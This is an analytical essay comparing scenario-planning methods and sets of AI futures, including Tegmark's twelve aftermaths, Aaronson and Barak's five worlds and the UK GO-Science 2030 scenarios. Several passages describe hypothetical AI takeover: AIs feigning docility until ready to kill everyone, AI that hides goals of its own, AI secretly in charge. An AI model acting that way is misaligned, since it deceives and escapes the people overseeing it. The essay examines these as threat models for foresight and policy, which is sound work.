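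The bigger fault was overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that responsible opinion could be found giving each item a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant only that most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser leans against that reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener put at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so if the main list was more likely than this, every item on it had to be above 83 per cent. A success rate of 45 per cent is then very poor. Even untrained people answering general knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

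The eight variations are much harder to grade than the list. A judge can decide whether satellites broadcast to homes in 2000, but there is no agreed point at which a world falls into "greater disarray". By 2000 Soviet communism had collapsed, while trade tied countries together more closely than in 1967. In the book's headings, communism erodes in one of the inward-looking worlds and one of the disorderly ones, but in neither of the integrated worlds. A critic could call that a miss, though a defender could reply that two of the eight variations did prepare readers for the decline of communism, and that Kahn and Wiener had said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. That disclaimer also covers the list, which has been graded anyway.

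The economic projections fall between the two. Kahn and Wiener divided the countries of the year 2000 into five classes by income per head, from preindustrial ($50 to $200) to postindustrial (more than $4,000). They presumed that China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would all be partially industrialised by then. A statistician could check this after correcting for inflation.

### Starting from the end states

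Kahn and Wiener started with trends and used them to construct possible future worlds. Zwicky started with dimensions and combined their values. A third approach sets the end states first, then fills in the dimensions.

The SRI matrix, named after the Stanford Research Institute, is the simplest version. *The Current state of scenario development* describes a table with the names of the scenarios across the top, usually four, such as the expected future, the best case, the worst case and a highly different alternative. The organisers list dimensions such as population, environment and technology down the side, and the participants fill in the cells. Each column then describes one scenario, and each row shows how one dimension differs between scenarios. Paul Hawken and colleagues used the technique for their book *Seven Tomorrows* (1982).

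This spares participants the thousands of combinations in a Zwicky box and means nobody has to defend the choice of columns. "Best case" and "worst case" are risky headings because people will naturally put everything they like in one column and everything they fear in the other. Clean air, cheap energy and honest government then end up in the same scenario, whether or not they are related.

Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii at Manoa chose his columns by studying what people already believed. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009) he recalls that he, like many early futurists, first assumed there was one true future that good data and models would reveal. He kept finding incompatible accounts of it, each sensible if one accepted its premises. So he collected images of the future instead, from corporate plans, laws, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his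 own students, and concluded that nearly all of them belonged in one of four groups:

- **Continued growth:** the economy and technology keep expanding. Almost all official statements about the future assume this.
- **Collapse:** society breaks down or falls back to a simpler state, for environmental, economic, moral or military reasons, or because of something like a meteor.
- **Discipline:** people organise life around a set of values, such as religion or love of the land, because they think growth is unsustainable or destroys things that matter more.
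- **Transformation:** technology, or sometimes a spiritual change, produces a world that people today would hardly recognise, possibly with humans in a new form.

Dator insists that none of these is a best or worst case. Some people would welcome a collapse that ended the "economic rat-race", and Dator notes that lawyers, doctors and soldiers already make a living from other people's disasters. He also says that all four are equally probable in the long run. His evidence does not support this, because sorting images shows what people imagine, and by his own account they imagine growth far more often than anything else. Even if people imagined all four equally often, that would be weak evidence of what will happen.

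The four groups are archetypes, so they can apply to any subject. Dator calls this "deductive forecasting". IFTF's *A Methodological Interlude* reprints a passage in which he explains that he can deduce the general characteristics of any role or institution from each of the four societies. His example is the family, but the same method can be applied to a public library. Under growth, the library has more money and more competition from commercial services, so it might become a business centre. After a collapse, printed books on farming and medicine become valuable, and the library may need a guard. A disciplined society would probably expect the library to teach the shared values and remove books that contradict them. In a transformed society, people might get information directly from machines and keep libraries as museums.

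An archetype narrows the possible futures for libraries but doesn't logically entail any one of them. A disciplined society, for example, could just as well close its libraries and leave reading to the temples. Analysts use their knowledge of libraries to choose among the possibilities, which is presumably why Dator wants them to add the subject's history and present state before deducing its futures.

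He also wants people to experience the futures, not just read about them. In August 2006, at the start of a sustainability project called Hawaii 2050, his colleagues turned four large rooms at a convention centre into four versions of the islands, with objects, sounds and "representatives from the future". More than 500 citizens each spent 45 minutes in one future and 45 in another, and scribes recorded their answers to a set of questions. In the usual exercise, small groups read a page about one future and have to accept it as their life. They discuss which of today's problems have gone, which new ones have appeared, and what five things people should do now to bring about the good parts or prevent the bad ones.

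### Wood in four futures

The US Forest Service applied the whole method to a single technology. *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials* (Bengston, Dator and colleagues, 2016) describes the project, which ran from September 2014 to July 2015. Two of the four researchers came from the Forest Service and two from Hawaii, and they worked almost entirely through online meetings every week or two.

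Their subject was nanocellulose, which scientists make by breaking wood down into particles measured in billionths of a metre. It is light, strong, stiff and renewable. Researchers have proposed it for body armour, car parts, compostable electronics and solar panels that people could paint onto a surface. In one sense it continues the timber industry's move from whole logs to planks, plywood, particleboard and paper, with smaller pieces of wood at each stage. However, some cellulose nanofibres have damaged DNA or inflamed lungs in tests, though most studies of their effects used fibres from cotton, not wood.

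The team first stated its theory that technology is the main cause of social change. They then identified the driving forces that this theory implied, such as population, energy, environment and culture, and traced how those forces had shaped forestry since the Forest Service began in 1905. After reviewing what others had written about the future of forests, they gave each force a different value in each of Dator's four futures. They also looked for emerging issues that might interrupt the trends. Finally, they wrote four scenarios from the standpoint of 2050.

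| Future | Wood nanomaterials | Forests | The Forest Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | The price falls below $3 a pound in 2025, and they gradually replace oil-based materials in everything from cars to computers. | Companies plant huge numbers of fast-growing, genetically modified trees. Wildfires get larger. | Firefighting consumes so much of its budget that the US, Canada and Mexico set up a separate agency for it. |
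| Collapse | Activists attack the laboratories, funding dries up and research stops. Stray nanoparticles remain in the environment. | People clear most of them for farmland and fuel. | It disappears with the central government. Volunteers patrol what is left. |
| Discipline | With 3D printing, they let self-sufficient city-states make what they need locally. | They recover, because people live in dense cities and farm intensively. | Its district rangers enforce social as well as environmental rules. |
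| Transformation | Nanotechnology brings material abundance to Earth, the Moon and Mars. | The whole environment is artificial. | It merges with similar agencies into "The Sylvans", who help to run this world by consensus. |

The most useful comparison is between the growth and discipline scenarios. Nanocellulose succeeds in both, but under growth it supplies world markets, while under discipline it lets towns do without them. A forester who knew it would work would still not know whether to plan for plantations or for recovering woodland. In the collapse scenario, sabotage and lack of money end the research, so the failure doesn't show whether the material was any good.

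The last row is much weaker. The transformation scenario has a god-like network called Akua and several new species of human, but it doesn't mention wildfire, timber or who owns the land, so readers can't compare it with the others on those points. These gaps are a bigger problem than the scenario's strangeness, because the method depends on working the same forces through all four futures. Dator would not mind the strangeness, since his "second law" holds that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous, though he and his colleagues add that not every ridiculous idea is useful.

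The set also leaves out a rather likely outcome. Early in the article, Bengston and colleagues concede that nanotechnology may turn out to be "nothing but really cool engineering at very small scales", neither especially dangerous nor transformative. None of the four scenarios describes a 2050 in which wood nanomaterials support only a modest business in additives for paint and cement. That outcome would make a less interesting scenario, but a laboratory deciding how much to spend on the research would want to consider it.

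The team required a source for every detail and listed their reading for each future. They call this a factual basis. The list for transformation includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and the list for collapse includes several survival handbooks. Such sources show that someone has seriously proposed the idea, which is enough for a study of images of the future, but they do not make the idea more likely.

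A few details have dates, some of which have now passed. The growth scenario describes in retrospect a depression in the late 2010s and early 2020s, but the United States had a deep and very short recession in 2020. Since the researchers say that prediction is impossible, it would be unfair to fault them for this as Muehlhauser faults Kahn and Wiener for the 100 innovations. But the date only makes the scenario seem more precise than it is.

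Bengston and colleagues conclude that forestry's long tradition of forecasting has mostly continued current trends, while the range of possible futures is much wider than planners assume. They therefore recommend that the Forest Service aim for "evolvability", meaning the capacity to change its form and functions as conditions change, and make foresight a permanent activity, ideally with its own staff and outside experts. They also say that nanomaterials could meet the same kind of public opposition as genetically modified crops, so developers should discuss the risks openly from the start and pay for research on health effects. Finally, if electronics can be made from twigs, demand for wood might exceed what forests can supply.

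Most of this is sensible, but little of it seems to need the four scenarios. The comparison with genetically modified crops and the worry about health already appear in the article's background section. The case for evolvability depends more on the scenarios, because an agency that becomes a volunteer guild in one future and a moral police force in another can hardly prepare by refining its present structure.

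### Technology under different social orders

In the Forest Service set, society and technology change together. The British government's Foresight programme, which studied long-term questions in science and technology, left technology off the axes of its own set, Foresight Futures. The set, first published in 1999 and revised in 2002, was a two-by-two grid. One axis ran from individual to community values, and the other from autonomy to interdependence in governance. The four corners were World Markets, National Enterprise, Global Responsibility and Local Stewardship.

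Users of the grid have to ask who would want a technology, who would pay for it and who could regulate it. Under World Markets, for instance, nanocellulose would presumably spread wherever it was profitable. Under Local Stewardship, a district might reject it even if it was cheap, because people there would rather keep the trees.

With hindsight, the grid is more useful for measuring change than for forecasting it. Britain clearly moved towards autonomy when it left the European Union in 2020. Whether its people had become more individualistic or more community-minded since 1999 is far more debatable, so we can identify the half of the grid the country moved towards but not the corner.

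### What computing researchers use scenarios for

Few computer scientists used scenarios until recently. In *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, for papers from the ten years to January 2025. Of the 555 records they found, they kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. About two of these appeared each year until 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

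The vocabulary varies a good deal. More than half of the papers call what they do "speculative design", and about a third call it "scenario-based". Barnett and colleagues sorted the papers by their main aim:

| Main aim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what users and others affected need or value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
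| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to a novel technology | 5 |

In one of these studies, journalists played a Dungeons & Dragons-style game so that researchers could learn their views on deepfake detection tools. In another, blind and partially sighted people worked with spoken scenarios. People other than the researchers took part in all but three of the 59 papers. The most common form of participation, found in 21 papers, was also the weakest. Participants only ranked, chose or commented on scenarios, which experts alone had written in 19 of those papers.

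The table largely omits the traditional uses of scenarios, since none of its five aims is to forecast when something will happen or to check how a plan would fare in several different worlds. The search may partly explain this, because it covered a single library and did not include the phrase "scenario planning". But it did include "predictive forecast" and "strategic scenario", and neither became a category. A typical paper in the review studies how people feel about one possible technology, whereas Dator's method is used to explore what would become of that technology in four different societies.

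### Forecasts, questions and plans

Dated forecasts came mainly from the list of innovations in *The Year 2000*, the part of the book that least resembled a scenario set. Because the items on that list could turn out to be wrong, Albright could use them to learn where long-range forecasting works. The scenario sets mostly raised questions. Some were good, such as what a forest agency is for if the national government fails, but it is difficult to show that anyone acted differently because of them.

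Plans are rarer still, although Dator regards them as the purpose of the exercise. The full Manoa procedure has sixteen steps, and writing the four scenarios is the eighth. In the remaining steps, the people affected choose a preferred future, professionals design a plan that should work in all four scenarios, and managers assign staff and money to the plan and review it regularly. Bengston and colleagues warn that without named people and funds, the process often becomes "a paper exercise only". Their own project had completed the first eight steps when they published their article.

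## Which ideal-type end states have been proposed for AI?

Unlike the Forest Service's scenarios, which were meant for an agency with land, staff and a budget, three prominent sets of end states for AI came from individual writers who wanted to change what people argue about. Peter Frase, writing for the American left, described four futures in a 2011 article and expanded them into a book in 2016. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve in *Life 3.0* (2017). *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), a blog post by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, described five. Only Frase calls his worlds ideal types, but the other writers exaggerate too. Aaronson and Barak say they concentrate on extreme cases, and Tegmark says he chose his scenarios to span the spectrum of possibilities.

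### Four futures without work

Frase's article *Four Futures* appeared during the Occupy Wall Street protests. Much of the existing writing on life after capitalism dealt with how to organise work without bosses. Frase removed that problem by assuming that machines do all the work. The remaining questions were whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and whether people share them as equals or an elite controls them.

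Peter Frase calls a future with both abundance and equality communism. Machines like the replicator in *Star Trek* make whatever anyone asks for, using almost free energy, and nobody needs a wage. People still compete for esteem, but no single kind of status brings all the others, as money largely does now.

In rentism the same machines exist, but an elite keeps its power through intellectual property. A company licenses you a replicator, forbids you to copy it, and charges a fee for each cup of tea because somebody owns the pattern. This system is vulnerable because customers need an income to pay the fees. If the owners collect $100 billion a year in fees and pay $30 billion in wages, the other $70 billion has to get back to the public somehow, or the public can't go on paying. Frase sees jobs for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but expects software and drones to take over much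 of that work too. The owners as a group would then gain from a tax that returned money to consumers, but each owner would prefer the others to pay it.

In socialism, energy and materials are scarce and people are equal. The state plans consumption instead of production. Everyone receives an income as a right, which buys permits to use up a certain quantity of resources. People can trade these permits, somewhat as firms trade carbon permits.

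Exterminism combines scarcity with hierarchy. Owners and workers under capitalism are in conflict, but they need each other. Once machines do the work, the rich no longer need the poor, who still consume resources and might revolt. In Frase's account, the rich could offer welfare payments, but these might only lead to larger demands. They could also retreat to walled enclaves, but they would be safe only while the walls held. He fears that the rich would eventually kill everyone else.

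Workers' Liberty's *Battle now shapes future* (2017) counts automation as a third axis, which seems right. Two values on each axis give eight worlds, and Frase describes only the four in which machines have replaced labour. The four he omits include the present world. His set can't help anyone decide whether AI will take most jobs, because all four worlds assume that it has. Peace News' *Peter Frase, Four Futures* reports that he knew of the doubts about automation but still thought the exercise worthwhile.

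Frase's purpose was political. He wanted readers to see where several courses could lead, even if no society ever gets that far, so that they could avoid the bad ones. His model was the purely capitalist society in Marx's *Capital*, which never existed but shows how capitalism works. In the book, as quoted in a P2P Foundation review, he calls his approach "deliberately hyperbolic" and hopes to make the grim prophecies defeat themselves. He told Karlin, in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, that all four futures are in some ways already here, and that many readers find exterminism the most plausible. The exaggeration probably helped the book find readers. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, complains that scenario planning usually produces four plausible but unexciting futures, and credits Frase's use of science fiction with reviving the exercise.

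Frank Pasquale, a law professor who reviewed the book for Commonweal in 2017, objected to the abundance that half the scenarios assume. A printer that can turn out any number of houses still can't produce more of the best places to live in a city or more top positions in government. Nursing takes other people's time, which is also limited. Pasquale compared the worlds of abundance to dance in zero gravity, which is fun to imagine but would soon develop its own standards and have little to do with dance on Earth. He argued that if scarcity is the main economic problem, a theory of a world without it may be pure politics.

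Frase had answered part of this in advance. In his 2011 article, he takes from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* the idea that reputation stays scarce when goods do not, and concedes that "egalitarian" is a misnomer for a world with many hierarchies. That deals with fame, but someone would still have to ration the seafront flat, auction it or draw lots for it, much as Frase's socialist state rations energy. Pasquale's objection therefore suggests that abundance has two dimensions, one for things that machines can copy and one for things they can't, since communism could have plenty of the first and still need rules for the second.

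The P2P Foundation's review instead doubts Frase's assumption of scarcity. It argues that recycling, local production and an end to planned obsolescence would make his socialism rather abundant too, and so less distinct from his communism. It also finds both hierarchical worlds implausible, because file sharing has shown how hard it is to charge for what people can copy, and because cheap machines would let the poor do without the rich. This last argument works better for furniture than for AI, since a neighbourhood workshop can afford a 3D printer but not the data centre that trains a leading AI system.

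### Twelve aftermaths of superintelligence

Tegmark, a professor at MIT, looks much further ahead. His chapter on the next 10,000 years covers what might follow the race to build superintelligence, AI with general intelligence far beyond the human level. Superintelligence arrives in some scenarios, while something prevents it in others. Several scenarios include cyborgs (people with built-in technology) and uploads (human minds copied into software).

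The book compares the scenarios in a table, mainly by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, are in control, are safe and are happy, and whether anything is conscious. Tegmark's descriptions suggest the following answers to the first five questions, with "open" where a description fits either answer.

| Scenario | What happens | Super-intelligence? | Humans? | In control? | Safe? | Happy? |
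|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs coexist under property law | Yes | Yes | No | No guarantee | Some |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI runs society by strict rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and receive a guaranteed income | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Open | Open |
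| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while they feel in charge | Yes | Yes | They think so | Open | Mostly |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use its inventions | Yes | Yes | Some are | Open | Open |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Yes | Some | No | Open | No |
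| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research | No | Yes | Some are | Open | Open |
| Reversion | Society gives up modern technology | No | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Self-destruction | Humans die out before anyone builds superintelligence | No | No | – | – | – |

Only 20 of the 64 possible combinations of answers to the six questions make sense. If humans exist, so does consciousness, and the other four questions can be answered in 16 ways. If humans don't exist, they can't be in control, safe or happy, so only the answers about superintelligence and consciousness can vary, which adds 4 combinations. Zwicky would have gone through all 20, whereas Tegmark picked futures that people would recognise, some of which have the same answers to all six questions.

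Conquerors and descendants are the clearest example of two scenarios that reach the same end state by different paths. In both, AI exists and humans are gone, but in conquerors the AI exterminates people, while in descendants they leave willingly, proud of their successors. Most readers would care a great deal about that difference, but a table of end states can't show it. By contrast, the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper differ mainly in whether people are happy. Tegmark calls the dictator's Earth "a highly enriched zoo environment". Its inhabitants choose among sectors for art, learning, religion or parties, and everyone wears a bracelet that can sedate or execute them.

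Consciousness matters most in the scenarios without humans. IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* reports that Tegmark's worst case is a universe in which AI has replaced humanity and experiences nothing. He thinks the humans who proudly give way to AI in the descendants scenario would have made a terrible mistake if their heirs felt nothing. The longer list in *60+ Possible Futures* also has separate entries for a conscious and an unconscious AI that turns everyone into paperclips.

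Tegmark also argues against his own scenarios. In the libertarian utopia, AIs own most of the world's computing, and the only thing they want from humans is land. Many people sell them a little of it in return for an income for life. He doubts that this would last. One AI might overpower the rest, and none would have much reason to respect human property. Even if they did, they could persuade people to sell more and more of it. He adds that the law would let a psychopath torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. His critique resembles cross-impact balance, which checks whether the parts of a world support one another, though he uses argument instead of scores. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, gives each scenario a line or two and omits these doubts, which makes the twelve look more like options to choose from.

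Tegmark intended his twelve scenarios as something like a menu. He wants people to ask what should happen with AI rather than what will happen, because they are building it and can influence the result. The chapter opens with seven questions, such as whether the reader wants superintelligence at all and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He suggests that readers write down their answers before reading on and check them afterwards. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) put similar questions to the public and asked which of the twelve futures people preferred. The first count covered 14,866 people, but they had volunteered for a survey attached to a book about AI, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

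### Five worlds and a flowchart

Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds, each based on a different answer to open mathematical questions about how hard certain problems are for computers. In Algorithmica, computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In Cryptomania, some problems are so hard that strangers can use them to exchange secret messages over a public line. The five worlds rest on conjectures that exclude one another, so we have always lived in exactly one of them without knowing which. A proof could rule some of them out.

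Aaronson and Barak point out that their AI worlds depend on laws, institutions and human discoveries as well as on what AI can do, and that nobody could rule one out by proving a theorem. The future could be a mixture of several worlds or fit none of them, and humanity could move from one to another.

The AI worlds come from a flowchart, which amounts to three questions. Does AI change the world as much as earlier technological revolutions did? If so, does civilisation recognisably continue? And is the result good or bad for people? A "no" to the first question leads straight to one world, and the other two questions divide the rest into four:

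- **AI-Fizzle:** AI runs out of steam, or costs too much to replace people in most jobs. Like nuclear power, it has its uses but disappoints.
- **Futurama:** AI does much of the work of experts and reduces poverty, but it remains a tool, and people get used to it.
- **AI-Dystopia:** the technology is about the same as in Futurama, but it serves surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. Rulers also no longer depend on human subordinates, who could refuse an order.
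- **Singularia:** AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people as benevolent gods might.
- **Paperclipalypse:** equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people and wipe them out.

AI has progressed too quickly since 2023 to fit the version of AI-Fizzle in which the technology stalls early. The post also allows for a fizzle caused by cost or politics, which could still happen.

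The blog post's stated purpose is to make assumptions explicit, so that people who disagree about the risks can see where they differ. A commenter named Matt wrote that one camp worries about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia and another about Singularia turning into Paperclipalypse, so each treats the question they disagree on as settled. This useful clarification comes more from the order of the questions than from the five stories.

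Aaronson and Barak also consider, in rough terms, what regulation could do in these scenarios. It hardly matters in AI-Fizzle and isn't needed in Singularia. In Futurama, it should mainly keep power from concentrating, through antitrust law and open science, and perhaps require trials before release, as with drugs. In Paperclipalypse, anything short of a worldwide ban with military enforcement might delay the catastrophe by only a few years. They therefore suggest that policy might focus on the other scenarios, however likely doom is.

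This advice depends on how extreme they made the doom scenario. In the version they call canonical, AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready, then kill everyone so quickly that no smaller disaster comes first as a warning. Inspections and licences might achieve a good deal if AI systems took years to gain power and did visible damage on the way. A policymaker who accepted the advice would also be neglecting these milder scenarios, where ordinary regulation may help most.

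Readers also found worlds missing. The physicist John Preskill asked about one in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" probably belongs within Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you consider life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. This keeps the flowchart intact, but it treats merging with machines as a detail. The five stories all describe what AI does for or to people, which is hard to apply once nobody can tell people and AI apart.

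Another commenter, Malcolm S, thought the list lacked a world that changes fast and dramatically, for better and worse at once, so that people can't agree whether it has improved. The post partly allows for this by saying that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. It doesn't say the same about the more radical pair, Singularia (utopia) and Paperclipalypse (extinction). A third commenter, Isaac Grosof, would divide even that pair differently, counting a future full of joyful AIs as Singularia whether or not any humans are left.

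The sharpest complaint came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The post says that AIs in the canonical doom story have a strong but "weirdly-specific" goal, such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that doom doesn't require such a goal. An AI might have thousands of desires, nine-tenths of them easy to satisfy. If satisfying the rest would use up the nearby galaxies, and none of the desires required humans to live happily, people would still die. In his view, a story that requires one odd goal makes doom sound less likely than it is.

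Barak replied that the post had presented the single goal as the usual depiction, not the only route. He also thought that a thousand strong goals, meaning goals that demand all available resources, were "basically the same thing" as one. He mainly disagreed about whether AIs would have such goals. He wrote that humans can't name one of their own, and that most would recoil from any aim that used up even the Earth. People have learned to preserve other species, he argued, partly because nobody can foresee what will prove useful. AIs will also have a reason to conserve, because they will face an uncertain future however intelligent they become.

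Yudkowsky seems right about the description, because someone who expects doom to come from a single-minded AI might worry less about one with varied interests. Barak's argument gives AIs a reason to keep some humans alive, but not to leave humans in charge or make them happy. An AI that kept people alive in case they proved useful would fit Tegmark's zookeeper scenario at least as well as Futurama.

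### Sets that start from success

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, drew four "caricatures" of success to help researchers decide what to work on. In the first, AIs are helpers that do what their supervisors want. In the second, autonomous AIs do whatever they think best. The other two are a world where people have enhanced brains, possibly merged with AI, and one where nobody builds transformative AI.

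One critic objected that helper AIs might work on a research project for months without a human checking on them, so they could be about as autonomous as the independent kind. Byrnes agreed that the caricatures differ in several respects, but the one he cared about was whether anyone can say what the AI is supposed to be doing. A helper should do what its supervisor has in mind, but that standard is of little use for an AI that invents new science and has to act in situations no human understands. When an ideal type combines several traits, readers may focus on one that its author thought secondary.

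*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) collects proposals for a good world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board. It sorts them into five clusters, each with its own assumptions:

- **Abundance aligns incentives:** great wealth and better tools for bargaining make cooperation pay more than conflict. People must care more about what they have than about having more than their neighbours.
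- **Liberal pluralism:** groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone may leave. Something has to be strong enough to stop a superintelligence from blocking the exit.
- **Waypoint futures:** humanity puts off permanent choices until it knows more about what is valuable. The institutions that keep the options open must not become permanent themselves.
- **Cosmic bargains:** humans accept a limited share of the universe and leave the rest to AIs. They need some leverage, or AIs that offer the deal anyway.
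- **Preference extrapolation:** AI works out what people would want on reflection and brings it about. It must not slip in values of its own.

These are ideals in the everyday sense, and they don't form a scenario set like the other three. The map calls them "combinable ingredients", since one future could contain several. Some, like the cosmic bargains, specify a destination, while others, like liberal pluralism, specify rules that are supposed to produce good outcomes without deciding in advance what those are. The map also repeats Pasquale's point that competition for positional goods remains zero-sum under abundance.

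Its main criticism is that positive visions rarely explain the transition, the period when AI is already powerful but the institutions to manage it are incomplete. Tegmark does devote a chapter to how his end states could come about. He argues that a single power is likely to end up in control if AI goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman within days, whereas competitors would have time to catch up if this took decades.

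### One world in three sets

Suppose that by 2045 three companies run AI systems that do nearly all work, far better than people could. Energy and goods are cheap, though the companies charge for everything. The government taxes the companies to pay every adult an allowance, and most people live comfortably on it. Elections continue. The same AI systems run the police and, as far as anyone can tell, obey their owners.

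In Frase's set, this scenario is rentism, which draws attention to the allowance, without which the companies would run out of customers, and to each company's temptation to avoid the tax that pays for it. In Tegmark's set, it is closest to the enslaved god, which raises the questions of how long people can confine something cleverer than themselves and who controls the people confining it. Aaronson and Barak's flowchart leads to either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Someone living on the allowance might choose Futurama, but change their answer if the government ignored an election result and there were no human police left to refuse its orders.

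Changing one fact at a time shows what each set responds to:

| Change | Four futures | Twelve aftermaths | Five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rentism | Enslaved god | Futurama or AI-Dystopia |
| Energy runs short and the companies stop paying the tax | Exterminism | Enslaved god | AI-Dystopia |
| Voters turn the AI systems into common property | Communism | Enslaved god | Futurama |
| The AIs are secretly in charge, and kind | Rentism | Protector god | Looks like Futurama |
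| The AIs are secretly in charge, and plan to kill everyone | Rentism | Conquerors, in time | Looks like Futurama, then Paperclipalypse |

Frase's labels depend on resources and class, so someone who relied on them would watch energy prices and patent law and could miss a machine takeover. Tegmark's labels depend on who controls the AI. His "enslaved god" label covers both the second and third rows, although people starve in one and share everything in the other.

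## How are AI scenario sets built for governments?

Unlike Frase, Tegmark, Aaronson and Barak, who could choose whatever worlds made their arguments clearest, a civil servant who wants to test a plan needs scenarios that colleagues will accept as possible and that are close enough in time to affect a budget. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science, has built two sets of this kind, both about the year 2030. It made the first in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The second was published in June 2026.

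### Thirty-two futures, thirteen, five

The first set had to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and reviews. They began with 27 uncertainties, such as how autonomous AI would become and whether supply chains would stay global. The team grouped these into five dimensions: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.

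The team defined two extreme outcomes for each dimension. On access, for example, either big technology companies own most of the leading systems and control who can use them, or start-ups and open-source developers run many systems of their own. GO-Science called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

Two outcomes on each of five dimensions give 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to test every outcome for consistency with every other, and kept 13 combinations. Experts then voted on which of the 13 were diverse and interesting enough, which left five. The consistency check had kept about 40 per cent of the combinations, far more than the 1 to 10 per cent that Ritchey usually finds, so the final set depended heavily on the vote. Any of the 1,287 sets of five that can be drawn from the 13 would have passed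 the check.

The chosen scenarios were Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and AI Disappoints. GO-Science then scored each from 1 to 5 on every dimension, which restored some of the detail lost by reducing each dimension to two extremes. None scored above 3 on global cooperation, so a department could not use the set to test its policy against a world where countries worked closely together. This also weakens the finding that stronger international collaboration was among the steps governments were unlikely to regret. GO-Science based that finding on the problems in the scenarios being harder to manage without collaboration. That may well be true, but the set contained no cooperative world for comparison.

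GO-Science also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the scenarios with members of the public. The participants put safety ahead of capability. They also found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, as might be expected given that GO-Science had deliberately left out any mostly benign scenario. GO-Science acknowledged that the public engagement was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and that the experts who developed the scenarios had worked so fast that they might have missed some evidence.

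### The 2026 revision

For GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials kept the same broad uncertainties but split labour displacement from adoption after comments from reviewers, because how widely people use AI is separate from how it affects their jobs. They also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from "access" to "capability", and renamed "safety" as "security". They rewrote the evidence and all the narratives using workshops and peer review, but do not describe a second vote.

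A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that almost anyone can afford the results. A high score for security means that AI acts as intended and serious misuse is less common. The narratives give these scores:

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
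| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread, and so does misuse | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches the average person at most mental tasks, and most people keep their jobs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable but replaces many office workers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
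| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides goals of its own | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(In an annex, GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the narrative and its chart both have 3.)

The new dimension separates two scenarios that would have had the same score for use under the 2023 dimensions. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 on adoption, but they score 2 and 5 on displacement. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and people direct teams of AI agents. In Take-Off, large companies run with hardly any staff.

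Augmented Growth is also the only scenario with new themes. GO-Science added it to better balance risks and opportunities, and it is the only one in either set that scores above 3 for cooperation. To make room for it, the team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the scenario that became Take-Off.

### What the officials left out

GO-Science writes its scenarios "policy off", meaning they assume the British government does nothing new. If a scenario contained a British law against replacing staff with AI, nobody could use it to find out what such a law would change. GO-Science concedes it is implausible that the government would do nothing new until 2030.

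The rule is also hard to follow. In the Augmented Growth scenario, allies that include the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Britain) agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, so the British government presumably agreed to them. AI has also transformed public services in that scenario, which is hard to imagine without a government decision to buy it.

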